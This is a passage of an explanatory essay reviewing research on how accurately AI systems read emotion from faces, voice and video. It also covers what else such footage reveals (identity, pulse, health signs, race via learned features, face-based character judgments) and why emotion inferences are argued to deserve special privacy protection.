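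Salas-Cáceres and colleagues call this a bias towards happiness, but most of the systems weren't simply labelling everyone happy. A system that did so on CREMA-D would have perfect recall and a precision of one in six, for an F1 of about 29, and most scored far higher. They seem to recognise a smile well but often can't tell the unpleasant emotions from each other or from a neutral face.

General models show a similar bias toward positive emotion when judging body movement. *Generative AI emotion recognition from bodily gestures and vocal tone* (Piterman, Dery and colleagues, 2026) compared three older Gemini models with human observers. The best of them, Pro 2, recognised 85% of positive gestures and 59% of negative ones, while people recognised 76 to 77% of both. None of the three models ever recognised "hurt", which they mistook for surprise, unfriendliness or, in one case, happiness.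 An empathic AI system with this profile would usually recognise that its user is happy but often miss that she is upset.

#### The wording of the question

A vision-language model needs a written question, and Salas-Cáceres and colleagues tried five wordings. BLIP-2 averaged 11% with one wording and 32% with another. The three wordings that worked best for three of the models worked worst for the other two. The table above somewhat overstates these models' accuracy, because the researchers reported the wording that scored best for each model on each collection.

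The researchers also needed a dictionary to turn free-form answers into the standard emotions, and it counts "bored", "embarrassed" and "confused" as neutral. Few readers will see decisions like this, but they affect the published accuracy figure. If a service provider changes the prompt, an accuracy figure from before the change no longer describes its system.

### How much better are the larger models?

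The vision-language models in that comparison are small. In *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models, including much larger ones, on 11,072 still pictures from four collections, giving them a list of emotions to choose from. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest, at 61.6%. Every model did better than random guessing, which would score 12.5 to 14.3%. Most models again found happiness easy to recognize, and nearly all did poorly on contempt.

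GPT-5 scored 23.2% and GPT-4o 22.9%. Zhang, Li and colleagues attribute these scores mainly to blurry pictures, which both models tended to label "neutral". In an earlier test on the clean WSEFEP portraits, GPT-4o had outperformed FaceReader 7. Webcam video from a dim bedroom is probably closer to the blurry pictures. Specialised training helped more than size. A 7-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained on about 360,000 labelled faces scored 68.8%, beating every general model in their test, including some ten times larger.

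Still pictures leave out movement and voice. Licht (2026), in *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs*, tested models including Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3 Omni on video with sound, which is closer to what a companion app receives. The models rated how emotionally aroused a speaker was, and Licht compared their ratings with the average of several human raters. On the RAVDESS actors, the best correlation was .715, for Qwen. Even a perfect system could not reach 1, because human ratings contain noise. Correcting for this noise raises the correlation to .83, which is about as good as human raters.

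Licht then used recordings of real speeches from the Canadian House of Commons. The best correlation, from Gemini 3 Flash, was .456, or .50 after the correction. The speeches weren't harder for people to judge, as human ratings of them were, if anything, more reliable than those of the actors (.83 against .74). Masking the background and cleaning up the sound did not reliably help the models, so poor recordings don't seem to be the only problem. The models judged sentiment better from a transcript than from the video.

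Sound matters a good deal when the picture is poor. *Face Is Not All You Need* (2026) benchmarked seven models on recordings with damaged or missing parts, and Gemini 3.1 Flash scored highest, with an F1 of 46.6. When facial detail was poor, removing the sound as well cut its weighted F1 from 49.8 to 37.3 and Qwen3.5-27B's from 46.8 to 30.8. Dimming the lights or turning away from the camera therefore hides less than a user may expect if the microphone is on.

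Some of the shortfall may come from how researchers score the models. According to *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (2026), scores based on extracting the answer from a model's written reply are too low, and better scoring moves the models from below to above the level at which experts agree on fine-grained facial emotion. These scores still measure agreement with what observers see in a face, and by that measure models may already match people on clear recordings.

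In the 2026 tests, a gap remained on ordinary footage of people busy with something else. Those tests mostly used light, fast models (Flash, mini and nano versions), which a company would also choose for live conversation because they cost less and respond faster. Larger and later models may well do better, so these scores can't be used to predict what next year's companion apps will be able to read.

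### Tests against what people say they feel

A system that agrees better with observers may not agree better with the user's own reports. For *Exploring effects of response biases in affect induction procedures*, Moulds, Meyer and colleagues (2023) showed 121 people happy, sad or neutral pictures with matching music or sound. The participants' own reports followed the intended mood, but valence scores from an older version of the FaceReader program showed no effect. Those scores cover only 99 people, partly because 21 refused to let the researchers film them.

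*Smile on the Face, Sadness in the Eyes* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares how accurately a system recognizes what people feel and what their faces express. The researchers filmed 121 people watching emotional video clips and kept 1,303 recordings. Each recording has one label for the emotion the person felt, based on self-assessment, and another for their facial expression. Using only the face and choosing from seven labels, their system correctly identified 30.2% of the felt emotions and 47.0% of the expressions.

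Most of that gap disappears when every emotion counts equally. Unweighted recall was 26.4% for felt emotion and 27.2% for expression, where guessing would give 14.3%, so the system was poor at both tasks. The gap is larger without equal weighting because "neutral" is by far the most common expression label, and a system can get many correct answers by using it often. Adding eye-tracking data raised the unweighted figures only to 28.2% and 33.0%.

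#### A robot that apologises

In the first of two experiments in *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (Hong, Kulić and Tian, 2026), observers watched 36 short videos of a robot handing objects to someone building a bird feeder and described the person's emotions in a sentence or two. Gemini 2.5 Flash described the same videos. The researchers converted each description into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then calculated the cosine similarity between the lists, which has a maximum of 1. Gemini's similarity to the observers was .860. A conventional system, which combined a facial emotion classifier with an object detector, scored .771.

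Gemini's lead came mostly from the wider scene. When the researchers made it answer in the same format as the conventional system, with one emotion word and a few objects, its emotion words alone scored .808 against the other system's .799, a difference that could be due to chance. Its advantage came from descriptions such as "concentrating on the task", which a fixed list of seven emotions doesn't allow.

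In the second experiment, 40 people packed bags of sweets while a robot brought them supplies. The robot deliberately stopped too far away, and Gemini described each person's reaction from video. The researchers compared these descriptions with what the participants wrote about their own feelings, and the similarity fell to .693. The two experiments' figures aren't strictly comparable, because the tasks differed and participants wrote down their feelings only after the delivery. A score of .693 is also a weaker match than it sounds, since the conventional system scored .771 in the first experiment with outputs as bare as "neutral person".

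After its mistake, the robot apologised with either a fixed sentence or one that Gemini had adapted to the emotion it detected. Of the 40 participants, 31 preferred the adapted apology, but their preference had no clear connection with accuracy. The similarity between Gemini's readings and participants' own reports was .697 among those who preferred the adapted version and .678 among those who didn't, and the difference was not significant. The experiment therefore doesn't support treating the popularity of an empathic reply as evidence that the system understood the user, an inference a company could easily make.

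#### When the subject is personal

El-Tawil and colleagues used speech and transcripts, not video, but their study is the most informative about when a system correctly identifies what people feel. They trained models on observers' emotion ratings of podcast recordings and tested them on speakers' ratings of their own emotions. They also tested general language models without further training.

The MuSE test set contains 273 unscripted monologues, and the speakers rated their feelings straight after each one. For arousal, the best speech model had a concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) of .48 with observers' ratings but .03 with the speakers' own. For valence, most models had a CCC between .26 and .34 with the speakers' ratings. More training on observers' labels is unlikely to fix the arousal result, because the observers' own arousal ratings had a CCC of about zero with the speakers'.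 For valence, the observers' CCC with the speakers was .30.

Results were better on the other test set, IEMOCAP, with .53 for arousal and .42 for valence. Its speakers were acting, and they rated themselves after watching their own recordings. El-Tawil and colleagues think the timing of these ratings explains why the speakers agreed more with observers. This makes sense, because people watching their own recordings see themselves from the outside, as observers do.

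They then sorted the passages by how much the content mattered to the speaker, on a scale from 1 to 5. In MuSE, the open language model gpt-oss-20B predicted the speakers' valence with a CCC of .8 at level 5, .49 at level 4 and close to zero at levels 1 and 2. In IEMOCAP, the CCC was .7 at level 5, .65 at level 4 and about .25 at levels 1 and 2. The same model assigned the levels, and the researchers checked only a tenth of them for obvious errors. The model may therefore have given higher levels to passages whose valence was easier for it to predict.

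Even with that caution, the result matters for privacy. An average accuracy figure combines small talk about the weather with talk about a divorce or a diagnosis. If the pattern holds in conversation with an AI companion, the system's estimates are nearly worthless for the small talk and quite good for the serious topics, so it is most accurate when the user is confiding in it. A provider therefore can't reassure users by saying that its system is only roughly right on average. The finding covers only valence, though, and it comes from what people said, so adding a camera might not have the same effect.

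### Whose faces do the systems misread?

An overall score can also hide differences between groups of people. In *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, Khan and Stinson (2025) examined AffectNet and RAF-DB, the two datasets used to train the DAN networks above. Both are supposed to show everyday expressions. In random samples of about 380 pictures from each, balanced across emotions, they judged 46.5% of the AffectNet pictures and 35.3% of the RAF-DB pictures to be posed.

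They counted a picture as posed if, for example, it showed a recognisable actor in a film or a plain studio background. They also counted smiles without raised cheeks as posed, which relies on the disputed idea that a Duchenne smile marks real pleasure. The exact percentages are therefore debatable, but much of what these networks learned as everyday emotion came from people performing for a camera.

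Khan and Stinson then ran two networks, one trained on each collection, on FairFace, a set of 108,000 photographs that annotators had sorted by perceived race. In a sample of 2,650 results, many of the people labelled angry, sad, disgusted or contemptuous were smiling or had a neutral expression. The table shows the share of these negative labels that were given to smiling or neutral faces.

| Race, as annotators saw it | Smiling | Neutral | Together |
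|---|---|---|---|
| White | 23.4% | 32.7% | 56.1% |
| Latino | 29.8% | 42.7% | 72.5% |
| Southeast Asian | 37.7% | 41.6% | 79.3% |
| East Asian | 35.6% | 47.8% | 83.4% |
| Black | 33.0% | 51.2% | 84.2% |
| Indian | 35.2% | 53.9% | 89.1% |

When the networks labeled a Black person's face negative, the face was smiling or neutral 84% of the time. Even for white people, the figure was 56%. Differences from white faces were statistically significant for every group, except that Latino faces did not differ significantly among smiling expressions and Middle Eastern faces differed significantly only among neutral ones.

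These figures are shares of the negative labels, so they don't measure how often a smiling Black woman gets such a label. They would also shift if FairFace contains more smiling pictures of some groups than of others. Khan and Stinson suspect that the training data is partly responsible, since only 4% of the pictures they sampled from AffectNet and RAF-DB showed people with the darkest skin. With so few of these pictures, they couldn't test whether the annotators were also biased.

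Most of the models Licht tested underestimated arousal, and more so for men than for women, so they rated women's arousal higher relative to men's than human raters did. On the RAVDESS actors, this gap ranged from almost nothing to .08 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the parliamentary speeches, it was about .03 for four of the five models, and the fifth had the opposite bias. These gaps are small, and Licht notes that their statistical significance depends on how one models the data. The human raters also scored the female actors about .055 higher than the male actors, so the models' bias may add to a human one. Nobody can tell from the recordings whether those women showed more emotion or the raters only thought so.

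There is almost no evidence on how accuracy varies with age or disability. Salas-Cáceres and colleagues, Licht, and Khan and Stinson report no results for either. Liu and colleagues' participants were between 18 and 40, and TANDE's were between 18 and 25, although many companion robots are meant for older people. Parkinson's disease often reduces facial movement, and facial palsy can keep one side of the face still, so a system that has learned from faces that move freely is likely to read such a user as neutral or sad regardless of what they feel. A service provider could measure how often this happens in current products with a modest test, but the test would have to include people with these conditions.

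### What can a service provider claim?

Each kind of test supports a different sentence in a company's advertising or privacy notice.

| What the company tested | What a good score lets it say |
|---|---|
| Labels for posed photographs | The system can name a strong, deliberate expression in good light. |
| Agreement with observers, on footage like its users' own | The system usually sees what an onlooker would see. |
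| Agreement with users' own reports | In conversations like those we tested, the estimates matched what users said they felt to this degree. |
| Users' opinions of the replies | People liked the replies. |

Only a test against users' own reports can show whether a message such as "you are sad" is accurate. A company that has tested against observers' judgments can have its avatar say "you look sad to me", a claim about appearance that the user can correct. Good results against self-reports apply only to the people, topics and camera conditions in the test. A single average can also hide errors that affect particular emotions or groups. Recall and false alarms for each emotion would show whether a system detects joy but misses fear, and results for each group of users would show whether it mislabels neutral faces as angry mostly when those faces aren't white.

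## What else can be inferred from the same video?

Even when a system misreads a user's mood, the video still shows her face, skin, movements and the room behind her. A company can infer some things from that footage far more reliably than her emotions. Other conclusions it might draw are only prejudice. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether a test could prove the inference wrong. A chest strap can check a pulse reading and a blood test can check a cholesterol estimate, but no such test exists for the claim that someone has a competent face.

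### Who the user is

Identity is the easiest thing to infer, because anyone who has the video can run ordinary face recognition on it. Models can also estimate age and body size. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Facial Foundation Model for Clinical Biomarker Prediction and Real‐World Mobile Deployment*, trained a model on photographs of Chinese hospital patients. In other groups of patients, its estimates of age, height, weight and similar measures typically correlated at about .70 with the true values.

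Some developers reduce video to facial landmarks or movements, hoping to remove identifying information. Chapariniya, Vuillecard and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Investigating Identity Signals in Conversational Facial Dynamics via Disentangled Expression Features*, using recordings of 1,429 people in unscripted video calls. Software fitted a three-dimensional head model to every frame, with separate numbers for the fixed shape of the head (300), the momentary expression (100) and the rotation of the jaw (3). The researchers discarded the shape numbers, trained a network on the other 103 from some of each person's clips, and had it identify the speaker in other clips.

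With up to 30 seconds of movement per clip, the network identified the right person 61.14% of the time, compared with 0.07% for random guessing. That is about 870 times better than chance. The paper reports 458 times, which doesn't match its own accuracy figure. Accuracy was about 95% when a person's training and test clips came from the same call, and 51% when they came from different calls.

The 51% is the relevant figure for recognising a returning user. Part of the 95% may come from the setting, because the estimates of head shape drifted between calls with lighting, camera angle and glasses, though head shape itself should not change. People whose estimates drifted most were the hardest to recognise. The network also only had to choose among 1,429 people whose clips it had trained on, and picking one person out of millions would be much harder.

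According to *Micro-Expression-Aware Avatar Fingerprinting via Inter-Frame Feature Differencing* (2026), people can recognise others from the movement of a neutral animated head, and two recent systems identified users from the signals that drive an avatar's face. *Unveil the Mask* (2026) lists statistics of action units among the personal cues. A log of action units may therefore be enough to link two sessions by the same person, even though it looks anonymous.

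### A pulse in the skin

Each heartbeat pushes blood into the small vessels of the skin, which slightly changes how much light the skin reflects. People can't see the change, but video frames record it, as *Validation of web-based remote photoplethysmography for heart rate measurement* explains. In remote photoplethysmography, software tracks the colour of the facial skin for several seconds, filters out movement and changes in lighting, and looks for a regular rhythm.

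*Towards passive heart health monitoring via smartphone camera* (Teasley and Poh, 2026) describes Google's test of the method in daily life. For eight days, 231 volunteers used their own phones while wearing a chest strap that recorded their heartbeats. The app filmed an eight-second clip after each face unlock, an average of 231 clips a day. The researchers kept the clips of 101 participants out of training. For these people, the heart rate estimates were off by an average of 6.09%, or about four beats a minute at a heart rate of 70. The error was 5.04% for people with light skin, 5.12% for medium skin and 7.84% for dark skin. These figures cover only readings that met the software's confidence threshold. The software obtained fewer such readings from people with darker skin, whose pulse is harder for a camera to detect.

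An empathic AI system works in less favourable conditions. Some of the outlying errors in Google's test came from people talking or moving their heads, as users do in conversation. *Vision-Based Facial Analysis for Screening and Symptom Estimation of Mental Health Conditions* (Guan and Yin, 2026) cites an experiment with 25 people in which heavier video compression raised the average error from 1.7 to 9.5 beats a minute, even when participants sat still. Training the model on equally compressed video reduced the error to 3.5, so a company that wanted to measure users' pulses could recover much of the lost accuracy.

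Frame rate sets a harder limit, because a camera needs to capture more than two frames per heartbeat, or about 2.3 frames a second at a heart rate of 70. Google's Gemini Live API accepts one frame a second, which is too slow. TANDE's five frames a second would be fast enough in principle, but its tiny grey images lack the colour the method needs. But these limits apply to the video the apps pass on for analysis. The phone's or laptop's camera usually films much faster, and the app could use that footage.

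A pulse is itself health information. In Google's study, people with a higher estimated resting heart rate were more likely to have a high body mass index and poor cardiovascular fitness. Pulse is a weaker indicator of emotion, because coffee and climbing stairs also raise the heart rate. Some researchers therefore look at heart rate variability, the small differences in the time between beats. Guan and Yin warn that a camera that measures average pulse accurately may not be able to measure these differences. At 30 frames a second, successive frames are 33 milliseconds apart, which makes it hard to locate each beat precisely. Guan and Yin also mention a system that recognised laboratory stress with 94.33% accuracy, but they could not determine whether the same people appeared in its training and test data.

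### Signs of illness and low mood

Some illnesses change how a face looks. Kidney disease, for example, can make it puffy or pale. Xu and colleagues had their model estimate 62 clinical measurements from standardised frontal photographs. In patients from outside the training group, the median correlation between estimated and measured values was .172, so the estimates accounted for about 3% of the variation in a typical measurement. Correlations were much higher for a few measurements, including red blood cell count (.478), a standard estimate of kidney function (.442) and "good" cholesterol (.430). For many measurements, the model added information beyond the patient's age, sex, height and weight.

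The model's estimates of cardiovascular measurements were also related to narrowed coronary arteries, with an AUC of 0.66. Given one patient with narrowed arteries and one without, the estimates rank the two correctly 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is too weak to diagnose anyone, but it could still interest an insurer that has images of thousands of people. The patients were mostly around 60 and photographed in hospital, so the results may not carry over to a younger user on a webcam.

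Depression can show in the face because depressed people often smile and move less. In *A novel approach to depression detection using POV glasses and machine learning*, clinicians wore camera glasses during interviews, and patients with major depression smiled and held a central gaze for less time than healthy participants. This difference between groups does not mean software can identify whether a particular person is depressed.

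Guan and Yin's review gives good reasons to doubt how well models can detect depression from video. On one benchmark, a model that used only video had a concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) of only .12 with participants' questionnaire scores. A model trained on video diaries and tested on clinical interviews had an F1 of 57.73%, not far above guessing between two classes. Other researchers found that a depression model relied a good deal on the headsets and microphones in the picture.

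Other systems have done better, but some of their results may depend on a different shortcut, recognising the person. On a benchmark from 2014, one system's average error was 5.11 points on a 63-point depression questionnaire. The benchmark's official rules separate training and test data by recording session, but they don't guarantee that the two sets contain different people. Chapariniya and colleagues' network recognised half of its speakers in a new call, so a depression model could in principle recognise a participant and repeat their earlier score. Guan and Yin conclude that the evidence supports research into tools that assist clinicians but does not support automatic diagnosis.

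Pain and fatigue also show on the face. People in pain often lower the brow and tighten the eyes, and drowsy people close their eyes for longer, which is why driver-monitoring systems track the eyelids. But a lowered brow and tightened lids are also part of the expression that basic emotion theorists predict for anger, and a user may close her eyes because they are dry. Inferring pain or fatigue therefore has the same specificity problem as labeling emotions, and a companion's maker would have to measure how often its system confuses these states.

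### Eyes and very brief movements

Toolkits such as OpenFace 3.0 estimate gaze direction along with emotion. Gaze estimates from a webcam are rough, but the service provider also knows what its app was showing at the time. It can therefore tell, within limits, whether the user was looking at a message or away from the screen. Whether the user was paying attention is less certain, because people also look away to think.

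The eyes also carry some information about emotion. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, eye movements alone identified 31.5% of felt emotions, slightly more than the face alone, although neither was very useful. The experiment used a dedicated eye tracker, which also measures pupil size, and an ordinary webcam would probably give less information.

Gaze can also help identify a person. *Lensless Gaze Is Not Private by Default* (2026) audits a gaze-tracking model and reports that an attacker could name the right person from the model's outputs alone 38.1% to 72.6% of the time, depending on which outputs were visible. The audit had no separate recording sessions, however, so some of this accuracy may reflect how each person's headset sat that day.

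Micro-expressions are facial movements that last a fraction of a second. According to the theory behind them, they reveal feelings that a person is trying to hide. Software that could read them reliably would be especially intrusive, because it would target what a user had chosen not to show.

The evidence that micro-expressions in video reveal hidden feelings is thin. Guan and Yin describe two of the main datasets. CASME II has 247 clips of 26 people, and SAMM has 159 movements from 32 people. CASME II was filmed at 200 frames a second and counts a movement as a micro-expression if it lasts less than 500 milliseconds in total or takes less than 250 to develop. An ordinary camera at 30 frames a second would catch a 100-millisecond movement in about three frames. At TANDE's five frames a second, it would miss half of these movements and catch the rest in a single frame. Even in a clear recording,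 a brief movement may come from speech, and people can hide a feeling without making any such movement.

Micro-expressions may be more useful for recognising people than for detecting hidden feelings. *Unveil the Mask* includes them among the movements that differ from person to person, and researchers can check someone's identity but not a hidden feeling.

### The room and the people in it

A full video frame can show a pill bottle, a cot, a religious picture or the view from a window. A vision-language model can describe any of them if asked. The service provider has a reason to keep the background, since it can improve the emotion estimate, as it did for Gemini in the bird-feeder experiment.

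*Smartphone monitoring of smiling as a behavioral proxy of well-being* (Poh, Liao and colleagues, 2025), a Google study, gives some idea of how often people would rather not share such footage. It analysed eight-second clips that phones recorded in the background while 233 adults used them. The software recorded only when it detected a face, and it cropped each clip to that face. Participants then reviewed the clips and deleted any that showed other people or anything sensitive. The median participant approved 84.4% of the clips, so half held back more than 15%, even though the software had already cropped out the room. The paper doesn't break down their reasons, and some may have disliked how they looked.

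A companion app's camera can also capture a partner or child who never agreed to be analyzed, and the same software can estimate that person's age, mood and perhaps pulse. Even cropped faces can reveal who was together. In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, Song and Shmatikov (2019) trained a network to identify people from cropped pictures of their heads. Using the numbers the network calculated for two heads, they could tell whether both came from the same photograph 88% of the time, compared with 69% for guessing. Shared lighting is a likely clue, though the researchers did not isolate the cause.

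### What a network learns without being asked

A network trained for one simple task also learns to recognise attributes that are not part of that task, which Song and Shmatikov call overlearning. Each layer of the network converts the picture into a new list of numbers, called features, and only the last step turns those features into a label. Overlearning happens because the early layers tend to learn general properties of images, which are useful for many other tasks.

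To measure the effect, the researchers assumed that an attacker could see the features but not the picture. The attacker runs other pictures with known attributes through the same network, then trains a second, small network to predict the attribute from the features.

| What the network learned to recognise | What the attacker then inferred | Attacker's accuracy | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, from a face | Race | 62% | 43% |
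| Sex, from a face | Which of 500 people it was | 34% | 1% |
| Indoor or outdoor scene | Which of 365 kinds of place it was | 31% | 1% |

In these datasets, the attributes were almost unrelated to the original task. Knowing someone's sex, for example, reveals almost nothing about their race, so race was not a useful shortcut for the first network. When the researchers trained the sex classifier only on faces of a single race, the attacker could still infer race about as well (61 to 62%).

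These were small networks, but later work found the same thing in stronger ones. In *TEMPER* (2026), an attacker could infer a person's sex from ordinary face-recognition features 96% of the time. *ID2image* (2023) found that features meant only to identify a person also encode head pose and even quite subtle smiles. A company that uses face recognition only for logins may therefore hold some information about its users' expressions.

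None of these experiments tested an emotion network, so applying their results to empathic AI requires a small extrapolation. It is safe for systems like OpenFace 3.0, whose feature extractor began as a face-recognition network. In practice, the risk depends on which data the service provider keeps. A stored list of features may reveal the user's identity and race, even if the provider never looked for them, whereas a stored word such as "sadness" does not. Song and Shmatikov also showed that a company can retrain an existing network for a new task with a small set of examples. Methods for removing unwanted attributes work only partly, as the section on technical safeguards explains.

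### Judging character from a face

People judge a stranger's competence or honesty within moments of seeing their face, but psychologists have found that these impressions have little or no basis in reality. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* (Lehr, Lothe and Banaji, 2026) tested whether language models that accept images make the same mistake, in 13 experiments with nearly 8,000 trials.

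The faces came from earlier research in which psychologists asked people to rate many faces, worked out which features made a face look competent to the raters, and used a computer to strengthen or weaken those features in ten base faces. In the first new experiment, GPT-4o saw 30 pairs, each consisting of two versions of the same base face, and had to choose the more competent or the more incompetent one. In 87.83% of 600 trials, it made the choice that human raters would typically make. The figure was 98% when the versions differed strongly and 70% when they differed only slightly.

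Other experiments replaced the question about competence with a decision, such as whom to hire as a university president or whose start-up to fund. The newer models' answers depended on the faces even more than GPT-4o's did.

| Model | Chose the "competent" face when asked about competence | Chose it when asked whom to hire or trust with money |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 94.3% | 97.0% |
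| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 95.7% | 87.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.0% | 89.4% |

These percentages measure agreement with a human prejudice rather than accuracy, because the people in the pictures do not exist and have no actual competence for a model to judge correctly. A model that scored 100% would only have reproduced the stereotype perfectly. GPT-4o's other choices support this reading. Asked which of two people was more likely to be a serial killer, a human trafficker or a fraudster, it picked the less trustworthy-looking face 68.7% of the time. Its judgments of monkeys also matched people's in 66% of trials.

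Lehr and colleagues suspect that the models exaggerate the human bias, since they estimate that people would make the expected choice only about 63% of the time. That estimate is rough because it comes from ratings in an older study. The researchers also told the models to rely on their instincts when uncertain, which a companion app would have no reason to do. Nobody in these experiments talked with a model, so it is conjecture that a companion would give simpler explanations or less credit to a user whose face looks less competent to it.

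Software that scores personality from video has the same weakness. Wu and colleagues describe research that predicts "apparent" personality, meaning the personality that observers attribute to someone. If a company stores the result as a fact about a user, it is recording other people's first impressions of her, which she would find hard to disprove.

### Weeks of weak readings

Averaging removes random error, so many poor readings can add up to a good one. Suppose, for illustration, that a single reading of a user's face correlates at only .2 with how she has felt in general that month. If the errors of the readings are independent, the average of *k* readings has a correlation of

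r(k) = .2 / √(.04 + .96/k),

which gives .54 for 10 readings and .82 for 50. TANDE collects 50 frames in ten seconds, but those frames share the same lighting, topic and tilt of the head, so their errors are far from independent. Fifty readings over several weeks come closer to the assumption.

Software can estimate an individual's heart rate from video. Google's software combined each day's clips into an estimate of resting heart rate that differed from a wrist tracker's figure by an average of 4.39 beats a minute. For people with dark skin, the error met the researchers' target of less than 5 beats a minute from the third day onwards.

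The evidence on smiles is about groups. Poh and colleagues ran a smile detector on 405,448 clips and found that smiles were weakest on Mondays and strongest on Sundays. This weekly pattern had a correlation of .92 with happiness in a large American poll. But the correlation was calculated from seven points, one for each day of the week, averaged across all participants, so it is little evidence of how well the method would describe one person's week.

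The study also re-used existing video. Phones had recorded the clips for research on heart rate, and the participants had consented to general research and development without knowing that anyone would analyse their smiles. The researchers count this as a strength, since people can't adjust their faces to an analysis they don't know about. Similarly, the provider of a companion app can use stored video for a purpose that neither it nor the user had in mind during the recording.

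The longest record covers 49 office employees of a Chinese technology company over 30 months. In *WELD*, Sun (2025) analysed 733,780 readings that emotion software had produced from ceiling-camera video. Daily and weekly rhythms appeared again. Each person also had a fairly stable baseline, as employees' average valence in the first half of their records had a rank correlation of .64 with their average in the second half.

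Sun then tried to predict from each person's first 30 days who would leave the company. The first analysis gave an AUC of 0.79. A survival analysis, which accounts for how long each person had been under observation, gave a comparable measure of 0.52, close to guessing. Much of the first result came from differences in how long people stayed in the data, which had little to do with their feelings. Sun similarly attributed the only major break in the group's measured mood over the 30 months to a software upgrade.

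Averaging also can't remove a systematic error. The software gave "angry" an average probability of .194, about four times its share in common training collections, and the averages of individual employees ranged from .10 to .36. Those with the highest averages tended to have downturned mouths or thick brows. Sun blames Western training data, though the paper also describes the software as adapted to Asian faces. Without self-reports, nobody can rule out that some of these employees really were angrier. If Sun is right that the software misread them, however, 30 months of footage only made a false result look more reliable, and the stable baselines may partly reflect employees' facial features.

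An AI companion would also have the conversation, which these studies lacked. Suppose it logs "sad" on six Sunday evenings, each time after the user mentions a call with her brother. No single reading would reveal that pattern, and her words would help distinguish real sadness from a tired face. This kind of inference is plausible, but neither Sun nor Poh and colleagues tested anything like it. Poh and colleagues had no record of what people were doing on their phones when they smiled, and they call analyzing on-screen content an important next step.

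## Why are inferences about emotion treated as especially sensitive?

Many privacy scholars want inferences about emotion to have stronger protection than ordinary personal data such as a delivery address. The case for this is less obvious than it is for health inferences, such as an app's estimate of a user's cholesterol from her face. Medicine has long been confidential, whereas people show their feelings to strangers every day, and software often misreads those feelings. The law is less clear than the scholars' position. Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga (2023) point out in *EU law and emotion data* that the European Union's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, does not explicitly list emotion data among the kinds it specially protects.

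The case for special protection, assembled from several writers, runs roughly like this:

1. People's faces show some of their feelings without their choosing it.
2. Feelings are among the most intimate facts about a person.
3. An emotion inference is new information, which the person never gave to anyone.
4. Other people and companies can use it against her.
5. If cameras read faces constantly, people start managing their faces for the camera.

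Each of the five premises is also true of things that people don't guard very closely. For example, people don't choose their accents, and a lender can act on a postcode. If inferences about emotion are especially sensitive, it is because all five premises hold at once, so a good objection to any one of them weakens the argument without defeating it.

### Expression without choice

Some expressions are deliberate, such as a smile to encourage a toddler. Others, such as a blush, are spontaneous and happen whether or not the person wants them to. Alexandra Prégent, a philosopher at Leiden University, observes in *Technosocial risks of 'ideal' emotion recognition technologies* (2026) that developers favour spontaneous expressions because they track inner states more closely. In her doctoral thesis, *Emotional privacy* (2026), she adds that early engineers in the field worried that people could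 "conceal their true feelings" and preferred theories of emotion that promised a way around this. If she is right, they aimed the technology at the expressions people control least.

Faces reveal little about emotion, as Durán and Fernández-Dols's results show, so a user who wants to hide her anger from a companion app will often succeed without trying. But she still doesn't choose which feelings show on her face. She has more control over what she types, because she can write "I'm furious", delete it and send "fine", but a camera that runs while she types has already filmed her writing the first version.

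### How intimate is a feeling?

In 1890 the American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis published *The Right to Privacy*, an article that shaped much of later privacy law. They argued that the common law already let each person decide how far to communicate their "thoughts, sentiments, and emotions" to others. They were also worried by new cameras that could photograph people who had not sat for a portrait.

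Feelings are intimate largely because they show whom a person loves, what she is ashamed of and what she fears. But many feelings are trivial, and few people would mind a company knowing that a cat video amused them. Chang (2025), in the conference abstract *The New Right to Be Let Alone*, notes that emotional data often mixes sensitive and non-sensitive information.

One answer is that medical confidentiality covers a sprained ankle as well as an HIV test, because a rule that required someone to inspect every entry first would protect very little. Another is that, if El-Tawil and colleagues' results hold more widely, the trivial readings are also the least reliable. Chang's point still matters in practice, because how sensitive an inference is depends heavily on what a service provider stores beside it. The word "sad" with no date or topic reveals almost nothing, while "sad whenever she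 mentions her husband" reveals a great deal.

A more radical objection is that people could live without this kind of privacy. The philosophy paper *Brain Privacy, Intimacy, and Authenticity* considers future scanners that make everyone's thoughts visible, and argues that this might not destroy close relationships or an authentic inner life. That may be true of friends who can all see each other's thoughts, but it is less reassuring about a companion app, where the company sees the user's feelings and she has no similar view into the company.

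### Information the person never gave

An emotion label doesn't exist until someone computes it, and the user may never learn that anyone did. Participants in Google's smile study, for instance, didn't know about the analysis.

When a woman tells a colleague that she is sad, she knows what he has learned, and she can stop there, add a reason or ask him to keep it to himself. When a system computes a label for her emotion, she doesn't know what she has disclosed. The arguments that people draw conclusions from what others show them all the time, that sharing a picture means sharing whatever follows from it, and that the user agreed to the camera don't account for this difference. Prégent similarly argues that a person can sensibly agree to reveal a particular feeling on a particular occasion, but that agreeing to continuous reading means giving up the ability to decide each time.

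Most privacy rules of thumb tell companies to collect less data. Roemmich and Andalibi argue in *Emotion Inferences in the Workplace and Healthcare* that companies should also limit what they infer from the data they have.

### Who else could use it

*A Duty of Loyalty for Emotion Data*, a 2025 book chapter, calls emotion data dangerous because it reveals so much and because industry and government want it so badly. Employers' interest is the best documented. Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi (2023), in *Emotion AI at Work*, trace it back to the 1920s, when companies began using interviews and surveys to uncover workers' unspoken feelings. Many were using lie detectors by the late 1970s, but Congress banned most private employers from doing so in 1988. Current products infer emotion from email, wearable sensors and video, and some security programs may use these inferences to look for employees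 who pose a threat.

*Emotion-tracking AI on the job* (University of Michigan School of Information, 2024) reports that more than half of large American employers use emotion AI on their staff. Roemmich and colleagues quote a very similar figure as an industry forecast, so the 2024 figure calls for some caution.

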